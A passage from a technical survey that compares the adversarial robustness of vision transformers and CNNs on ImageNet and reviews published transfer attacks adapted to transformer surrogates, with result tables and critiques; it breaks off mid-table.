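The recipe added 11 to 14 points to every model. The two models with stems finished 1.4 points apart, but their order changed twice along the way, so which one came out ahead depended on where the comparison stopped. The transformer led by two points after pretraining was added, and the CNN led by more than three after heavy augmentation was added.

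Pretraining also solved the problem that had made DeiT-S collapse, allowing both families to train with heavy augmentation from the first epoch. ConvNeXt also failed to train with heavy augmentation from a random start, so this difficulty is not unique to transformers.

The comparison is still not perfectly neutral. ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and ViT-S has 22.1 million, although they need about the same computation per image. Singh and colleagues also took their augmentation settings largely from the original ConvNeXt recipe, which may have helped ConvNeXt. The transformer was still gaining more than ConvNeXt from longer training when the researchers stopped.

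A third network in the study, isotropic ConvNeXt-S, isolates the effect of attention better than either of these. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and passes them through identical blocks, like a ViT, but uses convolutions instead of self-attention. It has almost the same number of parameters as ViT-S. After the full recipe, the two were almost equally accurate under AutoAttack, at 44.2% for ConvNeXt-S and 44.0% for ViT-S. With convolutional stems, ViT-S led by about two points, 48.1% to 45.9%.

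### The strongest models in these studies

Larger models trained with such recipes are far more robust than the pair from 2021. Singh and colleagues retested that pair on their own set of images and listed the results alongside those of newer models. The next table's figures are all for AutoAttack at 4/255, and the original DeiT-S appears under its own name. Another group trained the Swin-B.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | No attack | Robust accuracy |
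|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU, 2021 | CNN | 25 million | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2021 | Transformer | 22 million | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B with stem | Transformer | 87 million | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 million | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | CNN | 89 million | 75.2% | 56.3% |

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images. Swin's poor results under AutoAttack without adversarial training are evidently a weak predictor of how robust it can become with such training.

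Singh and colleagues trained their own models on ImageNet's standard training set alone, and starting from a model pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K brought no benefit. For models given two-step training, enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels raised accuracy under attack to 57.3% for ConvNeXt-B and 55.8% for ViT-B. This is surprising, since an attacker with the same ε has more pixel values to change in a larger image.

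At 8/255, a ConvNeXt-B trained further for that budget kept 33.2% accuracy, compared with 28.7% for XCiT-L, a somewhat larger transformer variant from another group. Among the small models, ConvNeXt-T kept 29.6% and ViT-S with a stem kept 28.2%. These results date from 2023, and models with more parameters or training data may have surpassed them since. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so Croce and colleagues invite stronger, custom attacks on the models in RobustBench.

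In more recent results for 36 architectures, transformers also had no general advantage after adversarial training. Awad and colleagues, who used these models mainly to study transfer, trained all of them at 2/255 with free adversarial training, which needs less computation. This method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and processes every batch four times in a row. The table gives accuracy on all 50,000 validation images under 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

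| Model | Parameters | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 60.6% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 22 million | 67.8% | 36.0% | 13.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 22 million | 68.1% | 39.8% | 17.9% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 87 million | 68.3% | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 87 million | 67.6% | 39.7% | 19.0% |

The small ViT beats ResNet-50 at the attack budget used in training, and the two are level at twice that budget. Each ViT does worse than a newer CNN of the same size. EfficientNetV2-S is the clearest case, because it also matches ViT-Small in accuracy on unaltered images. Awad and colleagues describe their training protocols as identical, but the CNNs used SGD and stopped early based on their loss on unaltered images, while the ViTs used Adam for a fixed 300 epochs. Stopping on that basis may also have made the CNNs less robust.

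The robust accuracies in this table are far below those of Singh and colleagues, who trained their models at the full 4/255 and with better recipes. Accuracy can also differ more between versions of one architecture than it does between most matched transformers and CNNs. In the list Singh and colleagues compiled, four versions of ViT-S without a stem range from 36.6% to 44.0%, and three versions of ViT-B range from 43.0% to 53.5%.

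### Attacks the models did not train against

The tie that Bai and colleagues found in 2021 between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with GELU is specific to the L-infinity budget the models trained against. Singh and colleagues attacked the same two models with an L2 limit of 2. An L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 6.1, so the L2 attack makes a smaller total change, but it can concentrate that change on a few pixels. DeiT-S kept 41.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 18.2%. With a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the figures were 21.8% and 3.9%.

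Much of this difference comes from particular designs rather than from convolution itself. Under the L2 attack, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%, above that of DeiT-S, and raised ViT-S's from 37.5% to 50.4%. Under the L-infinity attack, it added less than one point to ConvNeXt-T's accuracy. Singh and colleagues could not explain why such a small change helps so much against attacks that the models never saw in training.

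Among the larger models, the transformer still does better under the L2 and L1 attacks. With stems and the same two-step training for 250 epochs, ViT-B kept 56.3% accuracy under the L2 attack and 32.1% under the L1 attack, compared with 49.1% and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points better under the L-infinity attack.

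## Tests of why transformers might resist better

Transformers and CNNs are about equally robust after adversarial training, so the advantage that transformers trained without it have against small perturbations may not be inherent to their architecture. Researchers have looked for the cause of this advantage in the kind of image detail each network relies on, in convolution, and in how a ViT divides an image into patches.

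### Splitting a perturbation by frequency

Frequency analysis treats an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies change slowly and form broad light and dark areas, while high frequencies change within a few pixels and form edges, fine texture and noise. Shao and colleagues propose that CNNs learn high-frequency patterns that correlate with the labels but mean little to a person, and that ViTs learn fewer of them. If so, a perturbation made mostly of such frequencies would harm a CNN more than a ViT.

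They tested this with the discrete cosine transform. For each color channel, 224 pixels high and wide, the transform gives 224 × 224 = 50,176 coefficients. The coefficient (u, v) measures how much the channel contains of the pattern

cos(π(2m + 1)u/448) · cos(π(2n + 1)v/448),

where m and n are a pixel's row and column, and u and v run from 0 to 223. The pattern repeats every 448/u pixels down and every 448/v pixels across, so large values of u and v mean fine detail.

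The researchers took the perturbation δ from 40-step PGD, set some of its coefficients to zero with a mask M, and transformed the rest back:

x′ = x + IDCT(M · DCT(δ)).

The low-pass mask keeps the 32 by 32 lowest-frequency coefficients, with wavelengths of at least 14 pixels, and the high-pass mask keeps the 192 by 192 highest-frequency ones. The table gives robust accuracy at budgets of 0.26/255 and 2.55/255.

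| Model | Low, 0.26/255 | Low, 2.55/255 | High, 0.26/255 | High, 2.55/255 | Unfiltered, 2.55/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.9% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3% | 76.4% | 53.1% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 after a ResNet | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
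| T2T-ViT-14 | 78.0% | 75.8% | 49.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The ViTs clearly withstand the high-frequency part of the perturbation better. At the larger budget, ViT-B/16 has ten times the accuracy of ResNeXt-50 against it. ViT-B/16 has no advantage against the low-frequency part, where it does slightly worse than ResNeXt-50 and 20 points worse than ConvNeXt-S. All of the models fail against the unfiltered perturbation.

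These figures come from filtering finished perturbations, not from attacks designed to use only some frequencies. For a perturbation of random signs, the low-pass mask would let through about 2% of the squared size and the high-pass mask 73%. PGD may put more of its perturbation into low frequencies when it attacks a ViT, and the low-frequency part would then do more damage simply because it is larger. In the same experiment, ResNeXt-50's accuracy under the low-frequency part rose from 59.0% to 61.5% when the budget grew tenfold, from 2.55/255 to 25.5/255. A good low-frequency attack would not get weaker with a larger budget, so the filtered perturbations are far from optimal.

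### Whether frequency predicts robustness

Benz and colleagues filtered unattacked images and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing high frequencies hurt the CNNs more than the ViTs, and removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs most. They take this as a reason for the ViTs' greater robustness, but their results for MLP-Mixer conflict with that explanation. Filtering affected the Mixers much as it did the CNNs, yet PGD at 0.3/255 fooled Mixer-B/16 on 63.4% of images, about the same share as for ViT-B/16 and far less than for ResNet-50.

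A later experiment raises a more serious problem for the frequency explanation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) ran PGD restricted to low or high frequencies on a wider range of models. They focused on VMamba, which scans the patches in sequence instead of relating them by attention. The test images were easy, so the accuracies are higher than in other studies.

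| Model | Low, 8/255 | High, 1/255 | High, 8/255 | All frequencies, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 72.7% | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.6% | 65.0% | 8.8% | 31.0% |
| ViT-S | 72.8% | 77.1% | 11.1% | 18.7% |
| ViT-B | 80.7% | 85.7% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
| Swin-B | 94.7% | 61.0% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| VMamba-B | 94.3% | 66.6% | 10.4% | 33.1% |

The plain ViTs are again the weakest against low frequencies, and ViT-B is the strongest against high ones. But ViT-S falls behind ResNet-50 at high frequencies once the budget reaches 4/255 (27.9% versus 28.7%). Swin-B also uses attention, but its results resemble ConvNeXt-B's, so attention alone doesn't produce the pattern seen in plain ViTs.

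Resistance to high frequencies also did not make ViT-B more robust overall. Its 13-point lead over ResNet-50 under high-frequency perturbations at 1/255 shrinks to about one point when PGD can use all frequencies, because the attack can then exploit whichever ones work against each model. ViT-S leads ResNet-50 by four points under high-frequency perturbations but trails it by eleven when all frequencies are allowed.

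Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reached a similar view of which image frequencies make attacks effective. They computed adversarial examples on CIFAR and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD. They then blurred the whole attacked image with a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies, the CNNs classified attacked and ordinary images about equally well. As the filter let in finer detail, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones at low frequencies, and their accuracy on attacked images also ended at zero.

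Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two adversarially trained CNNs. As with transformers, the low and middle frequencies of the attacked images already did damage. Training can shift a CNN's weakness towards the frequencies where transformers are weak, without changing its architecture. It is therefore risky to attribute a frequency pattern to attention when the models also differ in training, as they do in the comparison by Shao and colleagues, whose plain ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

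### Attacking the spectrum directly

If PGD in pixels tends to produce fine patterns, it may favor the networks that ignore them. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore built an attack that can change an image's Fourier spectrum as well as its pixels. The Fourier transform describes each wave in the image by a magnitude M, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which fixes where its crests lie:

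F(x) = M · e^(iφ).

Their magnitude attack multiplies each M by a factor, their phase attack adds a shift to each φ, and their pixel attack adds a perturbation to the image as usual. All three minimize

λ · L2(x′, x) − J(θ, x′, y),

where L2(x′, x) measures the difference between the two images. A large λ keeps the attacked image close to the original, and a small one allows more damage. The researchers varied λ from 1 to 1,000,000.

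A change in phase has no natural ε, so Kim and colleagues compared the attacks by image quality, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If r is the root-mean-square change in gray levels, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255/r) decibels.

A higher PSNR means a weaker perturbation. A change of 8 gray levels gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels, a change of 2.6 gives about 40, and a change of 0.8 gives about 50.

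The ranking of the architectures changed with the kind of attack and its strength. In the range where attacks usually succeeded, the transformers withstood the pixel attack as well as the ResNets or better, but they were more vulnerable to the magnitude and phase attacks. Above 45 to 50 decibels, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to changes in the spectrum, and every transformer was more robust to the pixel attack. Under ordinary FGSM, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 decibels, but about equally vulnerable at 30 to 35.

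Image quality also helps explain why pretraining on more data seemed to make some ViTs less robust. Kim and colleagues found that a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K was more robust than one trained on ImageNet alone when image quality was below 45 decibels, but less robust above that. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested changes of one gray level, which corresponds to at least 48 decibels, and the ViT-B/16 with this pretraining did worse in those tests.

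The phase attack was the strongest of the three against the ViTs and Swin-B, while the pixel attack was the strongest against the ResNets. The phase attack mainly changed low frequencies against most of the transformers and high frequencies against ResNet-50. Confining it to the highest frequencies made it much less effective against ViT-B but more effective against ResNet-50.

Some of this must come from how well each attack searches. The pixel attack can produce any image that the phase attack can, so a perfect pixel attack would be at least as strong at the same PSNR. It was weaker on the ViTs, so it missed better perturbations. Limiting the phase attack to high frequencies improved it on ResNet-50, which could not have happened if the full phase attack had searched perfectly. The results therefore show that searching in pixels can overstate a ViT's robustness, more than they show which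 spectrum each network depends on. ViT-S/16's much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD also suggests that a weak search can overstate robustness.

Kim and colleagues suggest why the search is harder in pixels. They moved along a straight line from an image to its attacked version and measured how sharply the network's internal features changed direction. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the features turned sharply on the way to pixel-attacked images and much less on the way to phase-attacked ones. A gradient is a better guide when the features follow a straighter path. But they show this measurement only for these two transformers, so it cannot explain any difference between transformers and CNNs.

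In another test they combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.92% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, and ResNet-50 only 2.04%. The researchers conclude that transformers rely more on phase. However, ResNet-50 chose the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes far less often still (0.11%), and it assigned the other 97.85% of mixtures to neither image's class, so ViT-B may simply be better at recognizing badly damaged pictures.

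### Convolution in front of a transformer

Adding convolutional layers to a transformer tests more directly whether convolution causes the weakness. Shao and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with a hybrid that puts a ResNet in front of the transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The hybrid was more accurate on unaltered images, at 84.0% compared with 75.7%, but AutoAttack at 0.26/255 reduced its accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 39.8% for the plain ViT. Under PGD the gap was only 3.4 points. In the tests with filtered perturbations in the first table, the hybrid resisted the low-frequency part far better than the plain ViT and the high-frequency part far worse, which may explain the difference.

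Results for T2T-ViT, the hybrid that merges neighboring patches, are less consistent. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, T2T-ViT-14 kept 12.9% accuracy. Shao and colleagues compare this with 48.1% for ViT-S/16, but that model has more than twice as many parameters and extra pretraining data. DeiT-S, which kept 30.2%, is a fairer match because, like T2T-ViT-14, it has 22 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. The larger models performed about the same, with T2T-ViT-24 (64 million parameters) keeping 20.8% and DeiT-B (87 million) keeping 20.4%.

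The researchers attribute T2T-ViT-24's improvement over T2T-ViT-14 to its greater share of transformer blocks. But T2T-ViT-24 also has almost three times as many parameters, so its size could be the reason. The researchers also mention a mathematical link between attention and Hopfield networks, a family of memory models that had shown some robustness on handwritten digits, but they ran no experiment on it.

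Shao and colleagues displayed the output of each network's first block to see what the early layers learn. The CNNs' maps showed clear edges and lines, while the plain ViT's maps showed hardly any. But the researchers enlarged the ViTs' images to 1,792 pixels a side, eight times the width the CNNs received, to get maps of equal size. A 16-pixel patch then covers an area only two pixels wide in the CNNs' version, too small to contain much of an edge, so the maps are weak evidence about what a ViT learns from images of normal size.

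With adversarial training, by contrast, the early convolutional layers, or stems, that Singh and colleagues tried made both ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust at several model sizes. Shrinking the image more in the earliest layers reduced the benefit.

*Robust Principles* (2023) examined the same choice in CNNs. Starting with 4 by 4 patches made a network more robust than the ResNet-50 baseline, but starting with ordinary convolutions helped significantly more. Shrinking the patches to 2 by 2 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by only 0.23 percentage points. Moving the 4 by 4 patches one pixel at a time, so that they overlapped as much as possible, almost closed the gap with ordinary convolutions. The advantage of convolutions therefore seems to come largely from overlapping windows, which a standard ViT does not have.

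Convolutional layers can also improve one kind of robustness without improving another. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that a stem of four convolutions raised ViT-S's accuracy on ordinary images but helped less than plain patches on images unlike the training data.

Convolution therefore cannot be a weakness in itself. The early layers may come to respond to fragile fine patterns during ordinary training and become less sensitive to them when training includes attacks, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

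### The two-image stripe experiment

Benz and colleagues designed a small experiment to show how shift invariance, a CNN's ability to recognize a feature wherever it appears, might help an attacker. Their training set had two images, one per class. Each showed a black stripe through the center of a gray background, vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. They trained a CNN, a ViT and a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each. DDN, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for a perturbation with a small L2 norm.

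| Network | Parameters | Norm, Carlini-Wagner | Norm, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The CNN was the easiest to fool. Against the fully connected network, the attack added mainly one faint stripe in the center of the image, in the direction of the other class, while against the CNN it added stripes all over the image.

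A simple calculation shows why repeated stripes could be cheaper. Suppose a network changes its answer when the evidence for the other stripe reaches a total of T. If it looks only at the center, the attacker needs a stripe of strength T there. If it adds up the evidence from K positions, a stripe of strength T/K at each is enough, and the L2 norm of the whole pattern is proportional to

√(K · (T/K)²) = T/√K.

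With four positions, the attacker needs half the norm.

Two images can illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how much it matters on ImageNet. A network trained on them only needs to learn the direction of one stripe, and a different random start might have produced different norms. The two attacks' results for the ViT also differ by more than a factor of two. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation but may not find it, so the lower figure is the better estimate. By that figure, the ViT is barely more robust than a fully connected network without attention. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague.

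Results on real images also limit the explanation. Singh and colleagues built a version of ConvNeXt-S structured like a ViT, with convolutions in place of attention. After adversarial training it matched ViT-S, even though it still applied the same filters at every position.

Convolution also gave the ResNets no clear advantage against actual shifts. Bhojanapalli and colleagues moved images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, trying 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 combinations per image. They counted a model as fooled on an image if it misclassified any of these versions. ViTs with 16-pixel patches were about as robust as comparable ResNets, but those with 32-pixel patches did much worse.

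### Patch borders and single-step gradients

The patch embedding leaves a grid in perturbations computed on a ViT, and Benz and colleagues saw square blocks even in the stripe experiment. The grid reflects how the network processes the image and would appear whether or not the network was robust, so it does not explain robustness.

Patch size has no consistent effect on robustness to small pixel changes. In the PGD tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues at 1/255, the ViT with 32-pixel patches was more robust than the same-sized one with 16-pixel patches in five of six comparisons. Shao and colleagues tested two Base ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimization. Under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, the one with larger patches had 48.9% accuracy and the one with smaller patches had 59.8%, but the gap was already there before the attack, when their accuracies were 63.8% and 76.7%.

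The patch embedding might still affect which attack works best. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that it makes FGSM relatively more effective on ViTs, but they did not test this by changing the layer.

Later figures from Malik and colleagues partly fit the conjecture. FGSM at 8/255 left ViT-B with 24.2% accuracy, against 54.8% for Swin-B and 51.3% for ConvNeXt-B, which start from much smaller patches. PGD reduced the accuracy of almost all the models to nearly zero. But ResNet-50, which has no patches, kept only 30.5% under FGSM, close to the 28.9% of the similarly sized Swin-T. Benz and colleagues had even found FGSM at 3/255 far less effective on ViT-L/16 than on ResNet-50. To settle the matter, someone would have to train ViTs that differ only in the embedding layer and compare FGSM with PGD on each.

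## Attacks adapted to the structure of transformers

Researchers used CNNs to develop most methods for improving the transfer of attacks, so when a transfer attack involving a transformer fails, the cause may be the attack as much as the model.

From 2021 on, several groups designed attacks for transformers that compute gradients on a surrogate transformer. They are useful when the attacker lacks the target's gradients, since an attacker who has them can simply use PGD. Each attack changes how the surrogate's gradient is computed, then uses that gradient in FGSM, BIM or PGD as usual, so every image still gets its own perturbation. The main experiments all allow perturbations of up to 16/255, and the iterative attacks take ten steps.

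### A classifier at every block

An ordinary attack on a ViT with a class token derives its gradient only from the class token that the last block outputs. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* that this wastes information, because every earlier block outputs a class token too. They had noticed that larger surrogates did not give better attacks. When the attack used momentum, perturbations from the 5-million-parameter DeiT-T fooled ViT-L on 63.84% of images, compared with 57.48% for those from the 86-million-parameter DeiT-B.

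Their first change is the self-ensemble. Write f₁ to fₙ for the blocks and g for the final normalization and classifier. The model's prediction is g applied to the output of fₙ. The self-ensemble also applies g after every earlier block,

F_k(x) = g(f_k(… f₂(f₁(x)))) for k = 1, …, n,

and the attack raises the losses of all n classifiers together. A DeiT with 12 blocks thus supplies 12 classifiers, though they share most of their computation.

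In the DeiT models, the first six classifiers have almost zero accuracy, because training taught g to read only the last block's class token. The second change, token refinement, inserts a small module between each block and g. The module arranges the 196 patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid, runs a convolutional block over them and averages the result into one vector. It then adds this vector to the class token, which has passed through its own linear layer. Naseer and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only these modules for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on one GPU.

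The next table gives fooling rates for PGD computed on DeiT-B, over 5,000 images.

| Target | Kind | PGD | With self-ensemble | With refined tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | CNN | 18.68% | 23.64% | 37.92% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 25.56% | 32.84% | 49.10% |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 34.08% | 43.56% | 56.90% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | Hybrid | 31.98% | 37.82% | 45.70% |
| TNT | Transformer | 52.76% | 64.20% | 79.56% |

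Refinement added more than the self-ensemble did on all five targets, but it requires a large set of labeled images, and its convolutions make the surrogate no longer a pure transformer. The convolutions are probably not the main reason for the gain, since refinement added 13 points on ViT-L and 15 on TNT.

When the attack used both changes and momentum, the larger surrogate no longer did worse than the smaller one. Images crafted on DeiT-B fooled ViT-L 81.28% of the time, compared with 79.12% for those crafted on DeiT-T. Against ResNet-152, the success rate was 16 points higher with DeiT-B.

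Naseer and colleagues conclude that perturbations from transformers transfer poorly only because standard attacks are badly suited to transformers. The PGD results don't show that this is the only reason, since PGD still failed on half the images against ResNet-152. Adding momentum and random transformations raised the success rate to 84.92%, which supports their conclusion better. Against ViT-L, however, this strongest combination worked just as well without the refined tokens (79.06%) as with them (78.90%).

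### Treating attention weights as constants

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, changed the backward pass through attention instead. One attention head outputs AV, where A holds the attention weights and V the values. Both depend on the head's input Z, so by the product rule a small change in Z changes the output by

d(AV) = A · dV + dA · V.

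The first term is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the attention weights. Wei and colleagues drop the second term by setting dA to zero. The forward pass stays the same, but in the backward pass attention becomes a fixed weighted average.

Suppose a head averages two values, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1, with weights a = 0.5 and 1 − a. If raising a pixel value by a small amount raises v₁ at a rate of 1 and changes a at a rate of −0.4, the full derivative is

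0.5 × 1 + (−0.4) × (3 − 1) = −0.3.

With the weights held constant, only the 0.5 remains. The sign has changed, so the attack moves this pixel value the other way.

Dropping the second term still lets the gradient reach the patches through the values, which setting SGM's decay factor for attention to zero would prevent. Wei and colleagues argue that attention weights depend heavily on the model, and that holding them constant also reduces the interactions between patches that earlier work had linked to poor transfer.

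They tested the idea on ViT-B/16 by dividing its 12 attention modules into three groups of four and keeping or dropping the weights' gradient in each group. Ten-step BIM with all of these gradients succeeded on 29.92% of attempts against other models, and with none of them on 42.47%. The eight combinations gave better transfer the more of these gradients the attack skipped. (Elsewhere the paper puts the unmodified attack at 26.97%, which would make the gain slightly larger.)

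The full attack has two more parts. At each step it picks 130 of the 196 patches at random, applies the perturbation only there, and updates only those patches. This works rather like dropout, since no patch can count on all the others being perturbed too. The attack also adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger L2 norm within the same ε. Average success rates for attacks from ViT-B/16 were:

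| Added to BIM | Transformer targets | CNN targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.97% | 10.63% |
| Patch sampling | 34.92% | 12.55% |
| Reward for a larger norm | 37.79% | 16.55% |
| Constant attention weights | 42.47% | 18.75% |
| Patch sampling and larger norm | 48.82% | 24.55% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% |

The reward for a larger norm is not specific to transformers, but on its own it gained 11 points against them, so comparing the full attack with BIM overstates the value of adapting to the architecture. Adding constant attention weights to the attack's other two parts gained about 10 points on transformers and 12 on CNNs.

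### The skip gradient method on a transformer surrogate

SGM failed against most images on ConViT-B when computed on a ResNet-50, but it works far better when computed on a transformer. Wei and colleagues computed attacks on four surrogates: ViT-B/16, Visformer-S, PiT-B (which shrinks the grid of patches as it goes deeper) and CaiT-S (which adds the class token only in its last layers). They used 1,000 images that every model had classified correctly. The table shows averages over the four surrogates.

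| Attack | DeiT-B | ConViT-B | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.08% | 25.58% | 20.78% |
| BIM | 33.53% | 35.30% | 17.88% |
| Self-ensemble, without refined tokens | 45.23% | 46.03% | 18.40% |
| Momentum | 56.03% | 58.25% | 39.65% |
| SGM | 60.53% | 60.68% | 38.42% |
| Full attack of Wei and colleagues | 63.85% | 63.70% | 47.95% |

SGM almost doubled BIM's success on DeiT-B and came within about three points of the attack designed for transformers. Wei and colleagues think SGM's emphasis on low-level features also helps with transformers. An attack that relies on CNNs responding similarly to shifted images did worse than BIM on most of the transformers. The self-ensemble was less effective because some of these surrogates have few class tokens or none.

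Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller benefit. With attack images made on a ViT-B, SGM raised PGD's success rate only from 17.07% to 22.72% on ConViT-B and from 25.99% to 32.57% on TNT-S. When Wei and colleagues made attack images on ViT-B/16 alone, the average success rate against transformer targets was 26.97% for BIM and 52.28% for SGM.

Momentum does not seem to explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues state that they built SGM on BIM, which does not use it. The decay factor may explain a little, because Wang and colleagues used 0.6 as a compromise between architectures, although smaller values worked better for ViT-B in their own tests. The two groups also chose their images differently and may have used different released weights.

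Momentum raises the absolute success rates. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used it in every attack they compared in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*. Their attacks built on ViT-B/16 succeeded against ConViT-B 66.0% of the time without SGM and 78.4% with it. But SGM slightly lowered the success rates of attacks from ViT-B/16 on all four ordinary CNNs. It also lowered the success rates of attacks from Visformer-S on five of seven other transformers, including from 39.6% to 29.5% on ConViT-B. A decay factor that suits a plain ViT may not suit a hybrid like Visformer-S.

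### Removing extreme gradients

Zhang, Huang and colleagues' own method, token gradient regularization (TGR), starts from the idea that a few unusually large or small gradients inside the network steer the attack towards features peculiar to the surrogate. A token here is one of the vectors that pass through the transformer, usually one per patch. The method changes the gradient at three places in every block:

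- At the queries, keys and values, it finds the tokens with the largest and smallest gradient in each channel and sets those gradients to zero. It multiplies the rest by 0.75.
- At the feed-forward network, it does the same but multiplies by 0.25.
- At the attention weights, which form a square table for each head, it finds the extreme entries and sets their whole rows and columns to zero. It multiplies the rest by 0.25.

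The next table shows success rates from ViT-B/16, all with momentum.

| Target | Kind | Momentum | With constant attention weights | With TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConViT-B | Transformer | 66.0% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| PiT-B | Transformer | 34.5% | 45.2% | 49.5% |
| Visformer-S | Hybrid | 36.5% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Inception v3 | CNN | 31.7% | 42.7% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 29.4% | 39.5% | 43.3% |

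TGR helped even more when PiT-B was the surrogate. It roughly doubled the momentum attack's success rate on both ConViT-B (from 37.8% to 76.5%) and Inception v3 (from 36.3% to 72.1%).

Attention again mattered most. Using TGR only on the attention weights raised the average success rate on the seven other transformers from about 50% to 63%. Using it only on the queries, keys and values gave 59%, and only on the feed-forward networks 51%. All three together reached 70%. (The averages in the paper are higher because they include the surrogate itself, which these figures leave out on the assumption that every version fooled it each time.)

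Zhang, Huang and colleagues support their explanation by measuring how much the gradients vary inside ViT-B/16. In the first four blocks, the variance was 70.9 with momentum alone and 6.6 with TGR. But multiplying numbers by 0.25 cuts their variance to a sixteenth, so much of this drop follows from the scaling. The drop therefore does not show that steadier gradients cause better transfer. Varying how many extreme tokens the attack removes gives better evidence. Transfer improved when the attack removed one token at each end instead of none, and worsened when it removed more than three.

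The scaling factors also have much the same effect as SGM's decay, which may be why combining the two methods helps little. When Wang and colleagues did so on ViT-B, the success rate on ConViT-B rose only from 26.65% to 27.22%. Their rate for TGR alone is almost 60 points below the one originally reported for nominally the same pair of models, so whatever lowered the rates in their ViT-B experiments was evidently not specific to SGM.

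### Changing the forward pass

The methods of Wei and Zhang leave the surrogate's internal computation on a given image alone and alter only the gradient. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, alter the computation itself. In a preliminary test, they found that switching off a few attention modules at random improved transfer, while switching off many could harm it. Their method is gentler. In selected blocks, it multiplies every attention weight by its own random number and applies a second softmax:

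A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and each number in M lies between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B they set d to 25 and changed five of the 12 blocks, so the multipliers run from −24 to 26.

The effect depends on how concentrated the attention is. If a vector's attention is spread evenly over 197 vectors, each weight is about 0.005, and the multiplied values lie between −0.12 and 0.13. The second softmax turns these into weights within about 15% of their average, so the attention stays almost even. If one vector has a weight of 0.5, a multiplier of 20 turns it into 10 and the softmax gives it about 99% of the attention, while a multiplier of −20 leaves it with almost none. The surrogate is therefore somewhat different at every step of the attack.

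Ren and colleagues point out that the random multipliers also shrink the gradient through the attention weights, much as holding the weights constant does. This shrinking cannot be the main reason for the gain, because removing that gradient completely in the same five blocks gave an average success rate of 60.6%, while the random multipliers gave 80.3%.

The second part of the method stores the output of each attention module and feed-forward network from one attack step to the next. If E is the current output, the surrogate continues with

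Ê_t = η · Ê_{t−1} + s · E_t,

with η = 0.3 and s = 0.8 for ViT-B. This is momentum applied to the network's internal features instead of to the gradient. If the stored outputs count as constants, the gradient through the module also shrinks by the factor s, which is close to what SGM does.

All the attacks in the next table use momentum, with ViT-B as the surrogate. The first column is an average over six transformers or hybrids and six normally trained CNNs.

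| Attack | Average of 12 targets | Swin-T | ResNeXt-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
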